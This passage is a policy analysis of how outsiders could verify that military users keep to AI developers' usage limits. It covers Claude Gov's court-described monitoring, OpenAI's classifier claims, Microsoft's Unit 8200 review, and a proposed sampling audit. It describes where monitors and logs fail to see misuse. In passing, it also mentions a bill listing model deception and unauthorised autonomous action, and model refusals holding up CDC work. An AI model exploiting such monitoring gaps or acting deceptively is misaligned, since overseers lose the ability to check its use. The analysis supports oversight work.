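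*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) helps explain the gap. It excludes voluntary company commitments because companies have no mandate to govern. It also excludes defence and national security, where rules are often unpublished and their absence from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence". Comparisons between companies face the same problem. xAI may have negotiated strict limits with the Pentagon and kept them private, but outsiders could not distinguish that from having no limits.

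## Whether anyone can check that the limits are kept

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether anyone keeps to the limits that companies have published. Three things need checking:

- whether the company follows its own policy when it approves customers and grants exceptions
- whether the customer keeps to the contract
- whether the public can find out about a failure of either kind

The company's files should record its approvals and exceptions, so an auditor could check many of them without seeing any classified prompts. Only the agency's records can show what its staff did with the model. The public depends on someone with access who is willing or obliged to disclose what happened.

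### The path of a classified request

The fullest public account concerns Claude Gov, because Anthropic had to explain to a judge what it could and couldn't see. Suppose that, before the Pentagon began removing Claude, an analyst at a combatant command used a contractor's software to ask for a summary of a month of intercepted calls. The August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes most of the steps, and the word "probably" marks the gaps:

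1. Anthropic had already handed the model to the department or its main contractor. Cloud providers and the department tested it before approving it for use. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests.
2. The analyst typed the request. The contractor's software probably added the intercepts and recorded who was asking.
3. A monitoring program gave the prompt a risk score and stored the score. It could not block the request, and Anthropic could not see the score.
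4. Claude answered or refused. Its training was the only Anthropic safeguard that could still change the result.
5. The answer probably went back to the contractor's software, and the analyst put it in a report or passed it to someone choosing targets. Anthropic had no direct view of this.

Judge Lin described the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, so Anthropic could monitor commercial users more closely than Pentagon users.

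A developer is also more likely to hear about refusals than about misuse. Refusals, like those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, become known because they hold up somebody's work. When a model carries out a forbidden task, the user gets what they wanted and has no reason to tell the developer.

A developer could ask the contractor how its model is being used, but other developers may hesitate to do so after the Pentagon held one such question against Anthropic.

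Much less is public about what contractors and cloud providers can see. An analyst's requests may pass through a contractor's software on the way to the model, but it is unclear whether the contractor's staff may read them or how long the contractor keeps them. A cloud provider can usually measure how much storage and computing a customer uses without reading the content. Only the agency can connect a request with what its staff did next.

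| Party | Claude Gov, from the court record | OpenAI's classified service, from its own account | Open weights on a disconnected device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | No prompts or risk scores | Runs classifiers, but how much its cleared staff can read isn't public | Nothing |
| Reseller or contractor | Handles requests, with unknown access to logs | None mentioned | Only what the device reports back |
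| Cloud provider | Tests the model and probably measures usage | Probably measures usage | Nothing |
| Agency | Potentially the request, the answer and the result | Potentially the same | Whatever the device stores, if somebody recovers it |

When an agency runs an open-weight model on a disconnected device, even the agency may not know how the model was used. If the armed drone boat discussed earlier carried a small downloaded model and sank, its log would be lost too. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. Microsoft (2025) says it cannot see how customers use its products on their own servers or devices. An army could fit the boat with a recorder that would survive a sinking, as aircraft makers do for crashes, but no published company policy requires one.

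### What OpenAI and Anthropic can verify

OpenAI made a stronger claim for its February agreement, writing that its architecture would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating its own classifiers. If the classifiers work on the classified network, OpenAI can see more than Anthropic could.

This would still not verify everything. Classifiers can examine what users ask the model and how it responds, but not what happens afterwards in another program, where an officer might approve a target after ten minutes of checks or after two seconds. OpenAI may be able to verify that nobody asked its model to steer a weapon, but it mostly cannot verify whether a person exercised real judgment over a strike.

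The word "independently" is also doubtful. The government grants the security clearances that OpenAI's staff need, and can withdraw them. A cleared engineer who noticed a breach might not be allowed to describe it to colleagues who lack clearances, possibly including the executives who would decide whether to end the contract. OpenAI has not explained how a warning would get from the classified network to someone who could act on it.

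OpenAI claimed less in July. Its principles refer to "highly sensitive environments where our visibility may appropriately be limited" and give government officials the main job of overseeing high-risk uses. The two statements can be consistent, since February's concerned one contract and July's covers every government partnership. But a classified military network is surely a highly sensitive environment, so a reader can't tell how much of the February claim still holds. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI can check some kinds of use in some deployments.

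Boaz Barak, the researcher who defended the deal on the blog Windows on Theory, accepted that classified settings make abuse much harder to detect. He thought companies couldn't report everything but "should at least be public about the process". OpenAI could follow that advice by publishing who reviews alerts, how quickly, and what they can do about them.

Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Claude around the Minab school strike, yet he maintained that a human had made the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that he couldn't know the second without knowing the first. He may have been relying on the military's assurances that people approve every strike. If so, his belief could be reasonable, but Anthropic was taking the military's word that it had kept to the limit.

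Each company had a reason to describe its visibility as it did. Anthropic needed to persuade judges that it couldn't interfere with military operations, and OpenAI needed to persuade its staff and critics that it could stop abuses. Anthropic's account is the better evidence because government lawyers had a strong reason to dispute it and produced nothing against it, while OpenAI's claim has not been tested in a comparable way.

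### Microsoft's review of Israeli military use

The best documented check on a military customer took place outside the United States and concerned a cloud service more than an AI model. It began after employees and journalists raised concerns about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology in Gaza. In May 2025 Microsoft reported that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI services to harm people or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms.

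On August 6 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence arm, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The system had been collecting millions of calls a day since 2022, according to the summary of the newspaper's reporting in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to the unit. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes. Microsoft told The Guardian it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit planned to store, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*.

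Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which had technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that neither the company nor its investigators opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers privacy. They worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

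Those records were enough to support parts of the story. In a September 25 message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), the company's president reported evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and let the ministry argue that its use had complied with the terms. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access".

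Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but the recordings probably survived, so Unit 8200 may have lost little. GeekWire, a technology news site, cites a report in The Guardian that the data was moved in early August, weeks before the switch-off, and that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Microsoft had promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts, periodic reviews of its policies, clearer guidance for employees, and a channel for them to report concerns anonymously. The company is also examining how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States.

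That last item may matter more than it sounds. Microsoft Israel's general manager, Alon Haimovich, left in May after an internal investigation, and the company put the office under Microsoft France, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. According to The Decoder, Globes reported that the investigation examined whether the Israeli office had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's work. Microsoft's summary mentions none of this. An employee cleared by a foreign military may know what that military is doing but be forbidden to tell headquarters. OpenAI's cleared engineers could be in the same position with their American customer.

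The summary also leaves out which services Microsoft disabled, although EFF, a digital rights group, had complained in May about the same omission. IPJC (2026), a faith-based group that files shareholder proposals, asked Microsoft's board for a public report on how well the company's checks prevent and detect misuse by customers.

Microsoft deserves credit for publishing as much as it did. The case shows a supplier can find signs of misuse in its billing records and emails without reading a customer's data. But Microsoft couldn't tell from those records what was in the calls or whether they had led to any strike. Its first review had also cleared the ministry, and the company began a second only because outsiders had supplied a specific allegation. In a classified American programme, a source who gave a newspaper that kind of information could go to prison. Microsoft could also switch the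 services off remotely, which Anthropic could not do with a model the Pentagon had already deployed.

### What public bodies can examine

An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a US government agency, is probably best placed to check a classified deployment. Inspectors general have a legal right to their agency's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. In principle, the Pentagon's inspector general could read the analyst's prompt, the risk score and the report that followed. But the defence secretary can halt an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence on national security grounds, provided Congress gets an explanation. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025 along with more than a dozen others.

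A watchdog may also have little interest in a supplier's rules. If an officer uses a model in a way that is lawful but breaks the contract, the inspector general might treat it as a minor procurement matter, even though OpenAI or Anthropic might consider it the most serious breach possible.

Congressional committees can hold classified briefings, call officials to testify and withhold money, as the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to do with Hegseth's travel funds. But they mostly depend on what the department tells them, and few of their staff have both the clearances and the technical knowledge to question it. A committee that finds a problem in a secret programme may be unable to tell voters about it.

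Courts can make more information public, but only when somebody sues. The Anthropic case put private emails, a risk memorandum and details of Claude Gov's monitoring on the public record. Without the lawsuit, outsiders might never have learned that the system stored risk scores its developer couldn't see. However, Judge Lin was deciding whether the government had punished Anthropic lawfully, so she had no reason to examine how officers had used Claude. In a case about such use, the government could ask the judge to exclude evidence as a state secret.

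In the initiative it launched in August 2026, OpenAI promised bodies like these $5 million over a year in training, technical support and credits for its own products. It will also work with them on pilot tools that help officials review the records behind a decision made with AI, including the model's inputs and outputs and the other software it used. The tools should work with other developers' models "where feasible". The oversight bodies will control the evidence and findings, and only authorised officials will see them.

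The tools could be useful, because nobody can read millions of prompts by hand. Leaving the evidence with the oversight bodies is sensible too, because a supplier shouldn't hold the results of an inquiry into its own customer. But the funding is small, a fortieth of the maximum value of OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award. Democratic governments' oversight bodies will have to share it, and some of it will be spent on OpenAI's own products.

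The larger limitation is that tools don't give anyone a right of access. They will help an inspector general search logs faster if the office already has them, but they won't help if the defence secretary has halted the inquiry. OpenAI also doesn't promise to hand over its own classifier alerts or its list of exceptions, which would help an inspector check the company as well as the agency. The public will learn the findings only if the officials decide to publish them.

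### Reporting duties in defence law

Congress requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees when it waives Directive 3000.09. The requirement is in section 1061 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the last such act to become law (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* says the report must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. Lawfare, a national security law publication, says the section gives Congress some view of the department's legal analysis.

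This is a check on the use of waivers, but a weapon that passes the normal review doesn't need a waiver, and the directive may not cover target-ranking software at all.

Section 6602 of the same act requires each intelligence agency to track the safety, fairness and accountability of its AI, among other things, according to Lawfare. The act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Such an assessment could show that a model is reliable without showing whether an officer used it within the supplier's limits.

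The next act was close to completion in early December 2026. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) bears the same date. Differences between the chambers remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The proposals below come from earlier drafts and separate bills, and the final act may change or omit them:

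- A House subcommittee draft contained a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee.
- The House committee's bill would have extended Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which an analyst called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.
- An amendment from Representative Valerie Foushee, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), called for guidelines on public transparency about the department's purchase and use of advanced AI.
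- A Senate bill, S.4656, listed "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action, in text published by GovInfo.

Extending the directive could have the widest effect. If it covered mission-planning software, the existing duty to report waivers might apply to that software too. However, the Arms Control Association notes that the House bill was less specific than the Senate's about autonomous weapons and military AI, and deferred more to the Pentagon.

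The Senate bill's list seems to cover only a model's errors. An incident programme could have the same gap, depending on how the Pentagon defined an incident. If a model helped a command build the profiles that OpenAI's contract forbids, officials might not count that as an incident, because the model had not malfunctioned. A useful duty would require the agency to report breaches of the supplier's limits as well as software failures.

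### A feasible audit

The Future of Life Institute notes in its index that some people want outsiders to verify AI companies' pledges, instead of relying on the companies' assurances. For military use, this would require reviewers with security clearances, logs for them to read, and a public summary of their findings.

Microsoft picked the law firm that reviewed it and published its own summary of the firm's work. For a Pentagon contract, an inspector general could instead appoint a small team of lawyers and engineers whom neither the supplier nor the command under review could choose or dismiss. The team would need access to the company's approvals and exceptions as well as the agency's records, since each side can break the rules without the other knowing.

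The agency would keep the logs on the classified network, in a form that users couldn't edit. Each entry would record the user's unit, the model version, the request, the answer, any risk score and any action that another program took as a result. For targeting, reviewers would also need the time between the model's recommendation and the officer's approval, so they could see whether officers were spending 20 seconds or ten minutes on each target.

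Reviewers could read a random sample of requests instead of all of them. If one request in a thousand broke the contract, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation. At five minutes per request, reading the sample would take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one person. A sample that size would almost certainly miss a breach that happened once in a million requests, so reviewers should also read requests with high risk scores and look for unusual volumes of use. They could also plant forbidden requests to measure how many the safeguards catch.

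The public summary could be short. An invented example would run:

*"We read 3,000 randomly chosen requests and 400 with high risk scores. Three broke the limit on domestic surveillance, all at one command, which has lost access. The supplier had granted four exceptions to its usage policy, two for foreign intelligence and two for cyber operations."*

Readers of a summary like this would learn that the limit had failed three times and that someone had acted, without learning any target, source or method. They could also compare suppliers, which they can't do now.

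#### Objections from secrecy and cost

Officials could reasonably worry about the logs, because a searchable record of everything a command asked a model would be valuable to a foreign spy, and each additional reviewer might leak it. Officers might also ask fewer useful questions if they expected a stranger to read them. Keeping the logs on the network where the requests were made limits the risk of spying, and the agency probably needs some record anyway to investigate mistakes. The effect on officers is harder to avoid, though most records that soldiers keep have the same effect.

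Even a count of breaches can reveal sensitive information, since a report of one breach at a small command could show an adversary that the command used a particular model. Reviewers could reduce this risk by combining several commands' figures and delaying publication by a year. The government already publishes the number of foreign targets under Section 702 and the number of FBI searches for Americans' data, so it evidently believes that some figures about secret programmes are safe to release.

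The main cost would be finding people qualified to do the reading. Engineers with clearances are scarce, and Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. A team of ten at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $4 million a year. That is 2 percent of a $200 million contract, but it could exceed the value of a small supplier's whole contract. Auditing only large contracts and uses closely connected to force or domestic surveillance would keep the expense in proportion, but would miss some abuses elsewhere.

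The reviewers would have no power to stop an operation and would report only on terms that the department had signed, though officials who reject private vetoes might still see the audit as one. The Pentagon could also refuse to sign an audit clause. If only one company insisted on the clause, it would be taking the kind of risk that led to Anthropic losing its contract, so Congress would probably have to require audits of every large supplier.

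A developer could start by having an outside auditor check whether it had followed its own approval process, how many exceptions it had granted to government customers, and whether any of them removed a limit it had promised to keep. Some of the details would be classified, but a developer wouldn't need the Pentagon's permission to publish how many requests its reviewers had refused.
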